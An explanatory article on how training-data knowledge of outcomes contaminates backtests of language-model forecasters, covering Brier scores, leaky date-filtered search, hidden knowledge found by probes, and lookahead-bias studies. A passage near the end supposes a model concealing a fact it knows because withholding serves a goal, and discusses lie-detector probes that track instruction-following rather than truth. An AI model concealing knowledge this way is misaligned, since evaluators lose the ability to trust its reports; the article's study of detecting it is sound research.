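# Explicit and implicit knowledge in language models: how outcomes in the training data shape forecasts the model says it makes without them

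## Testing a forecaster on events that have already happened

Researchers test large language models as forecasters by asking how likely an event is, such as an election result or a missile test, and scoring the probability the model gives. They often use events that are already over, which lets them score the forecasts immediately. But if an event happened before the model's training ended, the enormous collection of text it was trained on may describe the result. The forecast may then draw on that description even when the model says it does not know what happened. A model's explicit knowledge is what it states when asked, and its implicit knowledge is information that it does not state but that still changes its predictions.

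### Weights and cutoffs

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, selects one, appends it and repeats. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which number in the billions in a large model. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts its training text well, and then the developer freezes them. The weights don't store facts separately by date, so nobody can simply switch off everything the model learned about 2025.

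A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or no material. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a training cutoff of June 2026 and a release date of 1 September 2026 for that model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026. Stated cutoffs are approximate and can differ from the effective ones by months.

A forecasting question is pre-cutoff if it resolved, meaning its answer was settled, before the model's training cutoff, and post-cutoff if it resolved afterward. *Backtesting with LLMs*, an article by FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting systems, uses the New York mayoral race of November 2025 as an example. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the main model the company used at the time, had a cutoff of July 2025. It could not name the winner with web access turned off, so any prediction it made about the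 race was a real forecast.

### From a question to a score

A prompt is enough to get a probability from a model. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models the bare text of 3,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and asked for a number between 0 and 1. Other set-ups add the rules for settling the question, a date and a request for a short rationale. The model generates this number as text, and sometimes its answer contains no usable number. For one of the six models, Li and colleagues could score only 1,152 of about 1,500 answers in one half of the sample.

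The usual measure of such a forecast is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. If p is the probability and y is the outcome, 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the score is

(p − y)²

and lower is better. Take an event that happens. A forecast of 0.6 scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, and a forecast of 0.9 scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. A forecaster who answers 0.5 to everything scores 0.25 every time, whatever happens. Over a set of questions, researchers report the average.

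The score rewards honesty. Suppose that, on all the information available at the time, an event has a chance q of happening. A forecaster who answers p can then expect a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right vanishes when p equals q, so a forecaster does best by reporting the true chance. The second term remains however skilled the forecaster is. For an event with a 60% chance it is 0.24, and over many such events only a forecaster who has seen the results can average less than that. But because nobody observes q, a low average may mean either that the model knew the outcomes or that the questions were easier than they looked.

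For this reason, a raw score needs a baseline. Li and colleagues compared each model with a constant forecast equal to the overall frequency of "yes" in the sample. On questions they labelled post-cutoff, the constant forecast scored 0.216 and the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, a small improvement. However, Li and colleagues set the cutoff at 30 June 2025 but listed later cutoffs for three of the four Claude models, one as late as January 2026, so some of these questions were pre-cutoff for some of the models.

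A market price is a more demanding comparison because it reflects what people with money at stake believed at the time. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) scores each forecast against both the outcome and the Polymarket price on the date the model is supposed to be forecasting from.

### Why researchers backtest

The cleanest test is to collect forecasts on open questions and wait for the outcomes, which no training set can yet contain. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, runs a benchmark called FutureEval this way. AI systems now do well on live tests. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time in September 2026. According to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute found in July that AI agents were statistically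 indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark, ForecastBench. Since language models can forecast, a good score on past events does not prove leakage.

Forecasts can take months or years to resolve, but a developer who has just changed a prompt wants to know this week whether the change helped. So researchers backtest, which means they test the forecaster on events whose outcomes they already know. They pick a past date, restrict the system to information available then, and ask about events between that date and the present.

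Backtesting comes from quantitative finance, where it suits the trading rules being tested. A rule such as "buy companies worth less than ten times last year's earnings" uses only prices and earnings, so an analyst can run it on data from any past year. FutureSearch points out that nobody backtests a human trader this way, because a person who knows the result of the Brexit vote cannot say what they would have done in early 2016 without knowing it. Language models have the same problem, because they answer every question by drawing on a general knowledge of the world that extends to their training cutoff.

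This leaves events after the training cutoff as the safe test material, and few of them exist when a model is released. Claude Fable 5 was released on 9 June 2026 with a January cutoff, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page, a gap of a little over four months. For Claude Fable 5.1 the gap was about two months, so an evaluator who backtested it on release day could use only events from July and August. The cutoff does not advance with every version, since Anthropic's *Models overview* also gives the next one, Fable 5.2, a June 2026 cutoff. But when it does advance, some post-cutoff questions become pre-cutoff ones, so a benchmark that was clean for last year's models may be contaminated for this year's.

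A short window limits the forecast horizon as well as the number of questions. With two months of clean events, an evaluator cannot learn how well a model forecasts a year ahead. An older model with an earlier cutoff would give a longer window, but FutureSearch describes using one as a drastic loss of quality. Evaluators are therefore tempted to use questions about events before the cutoff and hope that the model can be kept from using what it learned.

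### How a backtest can go wrong

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026) catalogues the errors that such tests are prone to. It divides them into errors that make the score itself untrustworthy and errors that make a sound score a poor guide to real-world forecasting.

A backtest can be untrustworthy even when the forecaster doesn't know the outcome. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher uses the question for a backtest in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question already has an answer in 2025, that answer must be "no". A forecaster who knows the date of the test can work this out without knowing that she died. Paleka and colleagues call this logical leakage. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one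 well-known dataset had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% in another. They propose keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

The wording of a question can also give away its answer. Some researchers have a language model write questions from old news articles, which report what happened far more often than what did not. One such dataset includes a question about whether someone will find a body inside a trash can on a particular block of a particular street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would think to ask that beforehand, so the question itself suggests that the answer is "yes". Paleka and colleagues measured this effect by training a small language model released in 2021 on the earlier questions in the dataset and testing it on the later ones, without giving it any documents to read. It answered more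 than 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. A model released in 2021 could not have memorized the events of 2024, so its accuracy must have come from patterns in the questions. On questions that people had written for the platforms Metaculus and Manifold, the same method reached only 55% and 59%. Researchers need to rule out this explanation before attributing a suspiciously good score to memory.

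The paper gives two further reasons to distrust a score. Search tools may return documents from after the supposed date of the forecast, and evaluators may rely too much on stated training cutoffs.

The other half of the catalogue concerns what a sound score would mean:

- **Copied crowds.** A model may have read human forecasts of the same event. People had been betting on Manifold since May 2023 on whether an AI would win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A model that repeats their odds matches human performance without adding anything. It has not learned the outcome either, so this is a different fault from leakage.
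- **Lucky bets.** Many questions hang on one event. A forecaster who in 2024 treated the result of the US presidential election as certain would have had about an even chance of looking brilliant on every question that depended on it.
- **Narrow topics.** Polymarket leans towards sport and cryptocurrency, and more than half of ForecastBench's questions came from a single database of armed conflicts.
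- **Misleading averages.** Take 50 questions with even odds and 50 about events with a 5% chance. Perfect foresight on all the rare events brings the average Brier score to about 0.125. A modest improvement on the even-odds questions alone, from 0.25 to 0.15, brings it to about 0.10, which looks better.

Paleka and colleagues show that published evaluations could have been inflated, but they say they have no proof that correcting the faults would lower the published results.

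### Documents and weights

Apart from clues in the questions themselves, an outcome can reach a forecast in two ways. A system that searches the web can retrieve a page written after the event. Or the information can already be in the model's weights, because the training data included text from after the date the model is supposed to be forecasting from. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, note that this second kind of leakage can happen even if the test question never appeared in the training text.

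Leakage through retrieval is the easier kind to study, and *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measures it. Many backtests rely on a search engine's date filter to exclude later information. The researchers took 393 resolved questions from Metaculus, ran 10 to 20 Google searches for each with the filter set to the day the question opened, and collected 38,879 pages. A language model then graded each page from 0 (no relevant later information) to 4 (directly reveals the answer).

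The filtered search returned at least one page with strong leakage (a grade of 3 or 4) for 71% of the questions, and a page that gave the answer for 41%. Only about 3% of all pages had strong leakage and 1% gave the answer, but a forecasting system reads dozens of pages per question, and only one has to leak. The grades are reasonably reliable. Two people scored 134 of the pages by hand and agreed exactly with the model on 76%, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

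Later information gets past date filters in ordinary ways. A missile-tracking database first published in 2017 passed a filter set to 2021, although its owners had kept adding launches through 2023. An article from 2016 revealed later events only through a box of related stories, one of which reported a launch in December 2023. One page gave 2020 as the date of its last update but mentioned Finland's entry into NATO in 2023. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and listed no war, which settled a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

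El Lahib and colleagues then measured how much the leaks improved forecasts. They gave an open model, gpt-oss-120b, 93 questions from after its cutoff, so that its weights could not supply the answers. With no documents it scored 0.244, barely better than answering 0.5 to every question. With documents free of later information it scored 0.242, and with only the strongly leaking documents its score improved to 0.108. This is close to a worst case, because every question had at least one page that gave the answer, and the model read the leaking pages without the other search results. An ordinary backtest would mix leaking pages with clean ones, so the leaks would probably improve its score less.

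Search can be limited to documents that existed before the outcome was known. Ye and colleagues store 25 months of public Reddit posts and comments, about 18 million documents, in a database that returns only items created before a chosen date. FutureSearch saves 10,000 to 20,000 web pages per question while the question is still open. Search still helps under these limits. In *Hindcast*, it improved the Brier score of eight out of nine models, in the best case from 0.234 to 0.179.

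A frozen archive does not remove knowledge of outcomes from a model's weights. Ye and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing models older than the events in the test, and they also instructed the models to use only what people could have known at the time. Such an instruction is easy to give, but Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which it did not make models forecast as if they really didn't know the outcomes.

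Leakage from the weights is sometimes obvious. A model asked today who will win the 2022 World Cup names Argentina with near-certainty, clearly because its training data included the result. It would be much harder to tell whether a model was drawing on the result if it put Argentina's chances somewhat above the pre-tournament odds, gave sensible reasons about the squad and its form, and, when asked, said that it did not know who had won.

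## Knowledge a model can state and knowledge that shows only in its behaviour

*Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models* (Hongler and Emil, 2025) defines a model's explicit knowledge as the set of questions it answers correctly with reasonably high probability. It defines implicit knowledge as everything a program could work out from the probabilities the model assigns to text. Under this very broad definition, a model that can tell legal chess moves from illegal ones implicitly knows perfect chess, because a long enough search through the legal moves would find the best one. Research on leakage needs the narrower sense of implicit knowledge introduced earlier, extended to include unstated information about an outcome that researchers can read from a model's internal states.

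Which of the two a researcher finds depends on the test, and an invented example shows how.

### One election, five tests

Suppose the city of Aldermere held a mayoral election in March 2025. In January, a prediction market gave the challenger, Rosa Lind, a 40% chance of beating the incumbent, Tom Hale, but Lind won. A model with a training cutoff of June 2025 had a few news reports of the result in its training data.

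In the simplest case, someone asks the model who won and it answers "Rosa Lind". This is explicit knowledge, although the answer can vary between attempts. *Cognitive Training for Language Models* (2026) points out that explicit knowledge depends partly on the decoding policy, the rule for choosing each token from the model's probabilities.

The model may also recall a fact when asked one question but not when asked another. For example, it may say it isn't sure who won the election, but answer that Rosa Lind is the mayor of Aldermere when asked who she is. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured how common such failures are, using 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the passage that originally led up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer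 four questions about it, two in the direction of the original text and two in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but they could not recall 26–34% when they had to answer immediately.

Rephrasing a question made no significant difference in this study, but reversing it did. GPT-5 recalled 83% of encoded facts when asked in the original direction and 74% when asked in reverse. Obscurity mattered more, with Gemini 3 Pro recalling 85% of encoded facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 63% from the least visited. A local election is more like the topics of the least visited pages, so one failed question is weak evidence that the model has encoded nothing about it.

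In the third case, the model replies that it has no information about the election, however the question is worded. An evaluator with access to its token probabilities adds "The winner was" to the reply and checks the probabilities for the next word. If "Rosa" has a probability of 0.8 and "Tom" 0.1, the model favours the right answer even though it never gives it.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found an extreme example of this in a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. They asked it whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a set of premises. It answered "yes" every time, although only half of the conclusions followed. But for a randomly chosen pair of one valid and one invalid conclusion, the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" was wider for the valid one about 89% of the time. The model's strong lean towards "yes" hid this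 difference in its answers. Correcting for the lean with a single number raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

If the token probabilities favour neither candidate, researchers with the model's weights can still examine the numbers it computes internally while processing the question. A small classifier trained on those numbers for other elections, called a probe, might pick out Lind as the winner.

Finally, the knowledge may show only in forecasts. Suppose an evaluator tells the model that it is January 2025 and asks for the chance that Lind will win, and the model gives 70%. That forecast alone doesn't show that the model used the result, because a forecaster who didn't know the result could have given the same number. Forecasts for many elections can provide better evidence. If the challenger really had a 40% chance in each of 300 elections, the best expected Brier score without the results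 is 0.24. A model that averages 0.15 has probably drawn on the results, even if it cannot name any of the winners.

These tests need different kinds of access. Anyone can ask a model a question, but many commercial services do not reveal full token probabilities, and probing requires the weights. Scoring forecasts needs access only to the model's answers, but it also takes many resolved questions and a good estimate of how uncertain their outcomes were beforehand.

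### What a probe is

When a model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the model's activations, and in Llama-3.1-8B each list has 4,096 of them. A probe takes one such list, h, and returns the probability that some property holds, for example that a proposed answer is correct. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

probability = σ(w · h + b).

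Here w · h multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, b is a constant, and the function σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. Researchers fit w and b to labelled examples and leave the language model itself unchanged. Probes can recover more than yes-or-no properties. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) used more elaborate probes to recover a model's forecast of the next number in a series before the model had written any digits.

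### The Inside-Out study

The most careful attempt to measure a gap between what a model holds and what it expresses is by Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. For a question q, they form every possible pair of a correct answer a and a plausible wrong answer a′. A scoring function S gives each answer a number, and the model's knowledge according to S is

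K = (pairs in which S(q, a) > S(q, a′)) ÷ (all pairs).

If K is 1, every correct answer ranks above every wrong one, which the researchers treat as perfect knowledge. The measure works with any way of scoring answers, so they could apply it to both a model's outputs and its activations.

The researchers used three external scores, which rely only on token probabilities. The first is the probability that the model generates the answer, found by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. The second adjusts this for length, since long answers otherwise score low. For the third, the researchers showed the model a proposed answer, asked whether it was correct, and recorded the probability of "correct". The internal score came from a linear probe that read the model's activations for the question and the answer together. They said that a model had hidden knowledge if the probe's average K was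 statistically significantly higher than that of every external score.

The researchers tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each model answered about 1,700 questions of four types: who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician and who wrote a book. The researchers chose these types because the answers are hard to guess and each question has one clear answer. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the true answer if it had not come up. A different language model marked the answers. The researchers checked 1,080 of its marks by hand and, after weighting them to match the full set, found that more than 99% were accurate.

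The probe beat every external score for all three models and all four types of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best external score, a relative difference like that between 0.5 and 0.7. The difference ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01, and it never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. The candidates included two correct answers and four wrong ones, giving eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Generation probability ranked three pairs correctly, the model's own judgement of correctness five, and the probe all eight.

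For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never generated it. Failing to generate the true answer limits how much the hidden knowledge can help in practice. The models were right 21% of the time when they gave their single most likely continuation. Choosing the answer the probe ranked highest among the 1,000 samples raised this to 24%, and adding the true answer to the candidates when it was missing raised it to 32%.

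The result means that a forecasting model can fail to name a winner in a thousand attempts and still hold information that favours that winner. But the study covered small models and static facts, with one wording per question. Its definition also requires the internal score to beat every possible external score, and the researchers could test only three.

### Whether the probe found the fact or learned it

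A probe is itself trained, so its correct answers may come from that training rather than from the model's knowledge. If its training examples include Lind's victory, it may have learned the result from them. Even without that example, a flexible enough probe might learn to do the task itself, using activations that contain little more than the words of the question.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, then trained the same kinds of probes to predict a random label assigned to each word in the vocabulary. No language model could have learned these labels beforehand, so a probe that predicts them well must be memorizing. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%.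 The larger probe was much better at memorizing, so its accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence about the language model. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents the same check.

The check has a weakness because activations record which word the model is reading, and a probe needs only that to look up a random label. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe scored 74% on random labels, although other tests in the paper suggested that it was learning little by itself.

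A more direct safeguard for fact probes is to test them only on facts that were not in their training examples. Gekhman and colleagues removed repeated and related questions. For example, if a test question asked whom one person had married, the training set could not contain the same question about the spouse. They trained the probe mainly on questions the model could answer, so that it would learn to recognize correct answers rather than familiar topics. They took the wrong answers from the model's own output, because a probe trained on far-fetched answers might learn only to detect answers to which the model gives a low probability.

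A probe trained on other elections might still learn a general pattern, such as that challengers did well in 2025, and choose Lind for that reason. A classifier that sees only the text is a useful control. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B would solve a maths problem, before it had written anything. The probes were right 60–76% of the time on three sets of problems, where guessing would give 50%. A text-only classifier reached 54–69%, so much of what the probes picked up was visible in the questions.

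Another control uses a second model's activations. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly. Probes on the model's own activations generally did no better than probes on another model's, but the models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions, so either one's activations could be used to predict the other's correctness. On questions where the models differed, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics. This is modest evidence that activations contain information specific to what that model remembers. In Aldermere's case, the most informative second model would be one trained before the vote, because it could have learned the candidates' reputations but not the result.

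### How much is really hidden

Villuri and colleagues argue that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the token probabilities. In their logic task, the probe ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones slightly more reliably than the gap between "yes" and "no" did. The difference was 0.076 in the smallest model and 0.008 in one with 8 billion parameters, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When models wrote their own conclusions, ten surface features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes.

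This criticism applies only partly to *Inside-Out*. A general bias towards "yes" does not affect K, which depends only on the order of the answers, and short names contain fewer clues than written conclusions. The tasks also differ, because a logic problem contains everything needed to solve it, while a question about an obscure record label depends on memory. The criticism still shows that researchers should check the token probabilities before they call any knowledge hidden.

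Calderon and colleagues, three of whom also worked on *Inside-Out*, suggest that knowledge that seems available only through a model's activations may be ordinary knowledge that the model can state in the right context. They found that letting models reason before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. If they are right, a model that cannot name the mayor of Aldermere in a quick test might still retrieve the name while writing its reasons for a forecast.

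It is also unclear what the probes detect. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether the statement is true. For example, a model may wrongly write that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it strongly associates him with the city, where he worked for years. The same association produces true statements about his career there. For Llama-3-8B, existing methods of detecting errors scored 0.48–0.69 on mistakes like this, where 0.5 is chance, and 0.86–0.93 on mistakes that did not rest on such an association. A probe could make the same error about Aldermere, because years of news coverage link Hale's name to the office of mayor and could make it look like a remembered answer.

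If a probe correctly finds Lind's victory in the model's activations, researchers still need separate evidence that this information affected the forecast, because a model can encode information without using it.

### Human precedents

Psychologists have studied both halves of this problem in people. Peter Graf and Daniel Schacter introduced the terms "implicit memory" and "explicit memory" in 1985. People with amnesia may not remember a list of words they have studied, but when they see the first letters of a word, they tend to complete them to form a word from the list. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known historical conflict and told some of them how it had ended. Those who were told rated that ending as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they had not known it, and most were unaware of the effect. The comparison with language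 models fails in three ways. Implicit memory is defined by the absence of conscious recollection, and a model's failure to state a fact is not evidence about consciousness either way. Fischhoff could compare his subjects with similar people who had not heard the ending, but researchers usually have no otherwise identical model trained without the outcome. A model also normally has no earlier judgement to restore, since it may never have forecast the event before training on the outcome. However, researchers can ask a model the same question thousands of times from the same starting state and inspect its activations, which they cannot do with a person.

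### Three reasons for not stating a fact

Suppose the model says it does not know who won in Aldermere, and then gives Lind a 70% chance. The first statement has at least three possible explanations.

One is failed retrieval, where the information is in the weights but the question did not bring it out. The model may then produce the name if it is given more context or a chance to reason first.

A model may also not state what it knows because the user told it to answer as if it were January 2025, or because its developer trained it to decline certain questions. *Cognitive Training for Language Models* notes that after such training a model may refuse a question that its earlier version could have answered. Role-play can have a similar effect. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) examines characters who hear speech in a language they do not understand, and it records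 replies in which the character correctly denies understanding but still uses what was said.

The last is concealment, in which the model withholds a fact it could state, without being instructed to, because withholding it serves some goal. This needs much stronger evidence than a wrong "I don't know". Researchers would have to show, for instance, that the model's answer changes with what it stands to gain while the question and the instructions stay the same. Villuri and colleagues also use the word "concealed", but only for information that is in the activations and does not reach the token probabilities, without implying a goal.

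Behaviour alone is often not enough to distinguish these explanations, because the model may write the same sentence in all three cases. Changing the prompt helps, but the result can still be ambiguous. If the model gives Lind's name after a rewording, the new prompt may have helped it retrieve the name, or may have avoided a refusal the developer had trained into it.

Probes do not settle the question either. Researchers often train them on examples in which the model follows its instructions. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that such a probe may be unable to tell the true answer from the one the instructions call for. It also shows that only test cases where the two answers differ can reveal which one the probe has learned. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested existing probes on models playing characters with false beliefs. In one version of the test, many probes became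 much less accurate and some did worse than chance, which suggests that they had been tracking compliance with instructions rather than truth.

A forecast that draws on the result contaminates the backtest, no matter why the model doesn't mention the result. The reason does matter for fixing the problem, because a model can obey an instruction not to mention the result and still use it. Hongler and Emil give a simple example of how hard it is for a model to ignore what it has seen. A prompt repeats the word "elephant" five times, then tells the model to disregard this and name five random animals. They argue that the earlier words will still affect the answer, because a model cannot simulate a version of itself that never saw them. Forgetting an election would be harder, since the model would have to simulate a version of itself with different weights.

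## How outcomes in the training data reach a forecast

News of an outcome can move a forecast towards what happened, but so can other things in the training text. For example, an invented company called Tarnholm makes batteries for buses. In June 2024 it announces that it will miss a debt payment, and in October it files for bankruptcy. In 2025 an evaluator shows the announcement to a model with a training cutoff of June 2025 and asks how likely it was, as of June 2024, that Tarnholm would file by the end of 2024.

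### Four routes

If the training data included reports of the filing, the model may remember it directly. Yan and Tang illustrate this in *DatedGPT* with a family of small models, each trained on text up to a different year. They asked the models to continue the sentence "The winner of the 2020 U.S. presidential election is President-elect", and the model trained on text up to 2020 gave "Joe Biden" a probability of 0.38.

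A model may also have learned the consequences of an event but not the event itself. Suppose an article from March 2025 mentions a rival that makes its batteries "in the former Tarnholm plant", and a court notice lists the machines for sale. Neither text reports the filing, but both are much more likely if the company failed. A recall query, which gives a model only a name and a date and asks what happened, could easily miss this knowledge.

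Training can also change which risks a model treats as important, even if the training data contains nothing about Tarnholm. Suppose several battery makers collapsed in late 2024 after losing their largest customer, and commentators wrote at length about the danger of relying on one buyer. A model trained on that commentary will give the danger more weight when it reads any company's documents, including old ones. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) gives the example of a 2007 article about housing. A model trained only on text from before the crash might label the article optimistic, while one trained on text about 2008 might label it negative.

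This effect is hard to separate from skill, because the lesson may be true and may improve forecasts about next year. But a backtest on the companies whose failures the model learned the lesson from will overstate how much it helps.

Lastly, outcomes can reach a forecast through the evidence in the prompt. Articles about the bankruptcy would have described the missed payment, often in the words of the June announcement. The model was therefore trained on many texts in which that wording appeared a few paragraphs from the collapse. When the evaluator pastes the announcement into a prompt, its wording alone makes a collapse a more likely continuation, because of an association that readers in June 2024 did not have.

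Lopez-Lira and colleagues found a strong link of this kind between news and dates. They gave GPT-4o about nine front-page headlines from a single day of *The Wall Street Journal* and asked when they had appeared. For days before the model's cutoff of October 2023, it named the exact date 47% of the time and the right month 90% of the time. For later days, the figures were 8% and 21%. They also asked for the level of the S&P 500 index on the next trading day, and report average errors of 0.01% before the cutoff and 0.22% after it. The second figure can hardly be right for a model that misdated the headlines by 457 days on average, so these are probably fractions, meaning 1% and 22%. Even with a 1% error, a day's headlines from before the cutoff were enough for the model to retrieve roughly where the index stood on the next trading day.

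Removing all text written after June 2024 would close these four routes, but the choice of which earlier text to keep could still leak information about later outcomes. *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* (Sarkar and Vafa, 2024) describes a collection of old financial news that covers only companies still in business years later. Small firms are more likely than large ones to close after a bad quarter, so the collection would leave out many of the small firms that did badly. A model trained on it would make forecasts that are too optimistic about small firms, even though every article in the collection predates the forecast.

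### How small pushes add up

Suppose a forecaster in June 2024 with no later knowledge would have given Tarnholm a 30% chance of filing. Log-odds are a convenient scale for showing how leakage changes this number. For a probability p they equal

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)),

which is 0 when p is 0.5 and about −0.85 when p is 0.30. Evidence for an event adds to its log-odds and evidence against it subtracts from them. Let the four routes together add 1.5. The table shows the forecast as this push builds up.

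| Learned push | Log-odds | Forecast | Brier score when Tarnholm files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.85 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | −0.35 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| 1.5 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.12 |

A forecast of 0.66 is ordinary for a company that has just missed a debt payment. It does not look like a remembered fact, even though the Brier score has fallen by three quarters.

Across many questions the effect is larger still, because training on outcomes tends to push each forecast in the right direction. For example, if 100 companies each had a 30% chance of failing and 30 did fail, an honest forecast of 0.30 for each would average a Brier score of 0.21. Adding 1.5 to the log-odds for the companies that failed and subtracting 1.5 for those that survived changes the forecasts to 0.66 and 0.09, and lowers the average score to about 0.04. Neither forecast is certain, but no honest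 forecaster could expect to score so well on these companies.

### COVID-19 among the risks for 2020

Real backtests don't come with a known honest forecast. Sarkar and Vafa dealt with this by looking for things that nobody could have predicted. They split an outcome Y into two parts:

Y = μ + ε.

Here μ is the best prediction anyone could make from the information available at the time, and ε is the rest of the outcome. Nothing known at the time can correlate with ε, so a forecast that does correlate with ε must contain later information. Sarkar and Vafa define lookahead bias as this correlation.

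Their first experiment used earnings calls, in which executives present a company's results to investors. They gave the openings of 1,000 calls from September to November 2019 to Llama 2-70B, a model from Meta whose training data extended past 2020. For each call, they told the model to consider only information up to that date and asked it for the company's potential risks in 2020. The model named COVID-19 in 6.8% of its answers, though the term did not exist when the calls took place. When they left out the instruction about dates, the figure rose to 12.2%.

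One of the calls came from Zoom, the video-conferencing company. The model reasonably listed a webcam vulnerability that researchers had discovered that summer. It also listed the COVID-19 pandemic, and competition as more companies moved to remote work. A search for only the disease's name would have missed the remark about remote work, which might have come from later knowledge or been a sensible inference from what was known in 2019.

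To look for such indirect effects, Sarkar and Vafa repeated the exercise with calls from autumn 2018 and risks for 2019. The share of answers that mentioned "pandemic" or "disease outbreak" was 2.2% for 2019 and 8.0% for 2020. Adding "supply chain" to the list raised the shares to 19.7% and 26.6%. They interpret the second comparison as a broader shift in which risks the model mentions, but most of the increase comes from the pandemic terms, which are in both lists. By subtraction, the share of answers that mentioned supply chains but no disease rose only from 17.5% to 18.6%. With 1,000 calls in each group, chance could easily produce a difference that small. The experiment is therefore good evidence of direct memory but little evidence of a broader shift.

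Their other experiment used elections to the US House of Representatives between 2014 and 2022. They gave the base version of the same model short biographies of the top two candidates in 732 races, told it to use only information from before election day, and asked who was more likely to win. The model picked the winner 70–80% of the time even when the margin was between 0.5% and 2%, although economists often treat very close races as coin tosses.

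This is much too accurate for a forecaster without later information, but some of that information may have come from outside the model's weights. The biographies came from Ballotpedia, which updates its pages, so some could have revealed who went on to hold the seat unless Sarkar and Vafa used versions saved before each vote.

### What GPT-4o could recall

Lopez-Lira and colleagues measured direct memory on a larger scale. They asked GPT-4o to recall economic statistics and share prices from January 1990 to February 2025, and compared its answers with the true values for dates before and after its cutoff. For the later dates, they told the model that its knowledge extended to the end of 2025.

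| Series | Average error before the cutoff | Average error after it |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Inflation | 0.04 points | 0.38 points |
| GDP growth | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |
| Ten-year Treasury yield | 0.06 points | 0.48 points |
| S&P 500 daily close | 0.6% | 16.9% |

There were only 17 months and 6 quarters of economic data after the cutoff, but the S&P 500 gives a firmer comparison, with 8,488 days before and 292 after. Almost all the guesses for the later days were too low, as one would expect from a model that had no way to know the market had risen. On another 62 days the model gave no usable figure.

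The model recalled share prices more accurately for large companies and for recent years. For a sample of the largest companies, its average error on month-end prices was 11% over the whole period before the cutoff and 3% for the years since 2014. For the smallest companies, the errors were 25% and 15%. Direct memory is therefore more likely to affect a backtest on recent news about famous companies than one on obscure companies in the 1990s.

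Lopez-Lira and colleagues then looked for the same information in embeddings, the lists of numbers a model produces to represent the meaning of a text. They wrote sentences that named an economic statistic and a date but stopped just before the figure, and computed an embedding for each. They then used a simple regression, fitted to the previous five years, to predict the missing figure from the embedding. For inflation, the predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the true values, compared with 0.33 for a five-year moving average. For unemployment, the correlations were 0.93 and 0.39. They found no such information for GDP growth.

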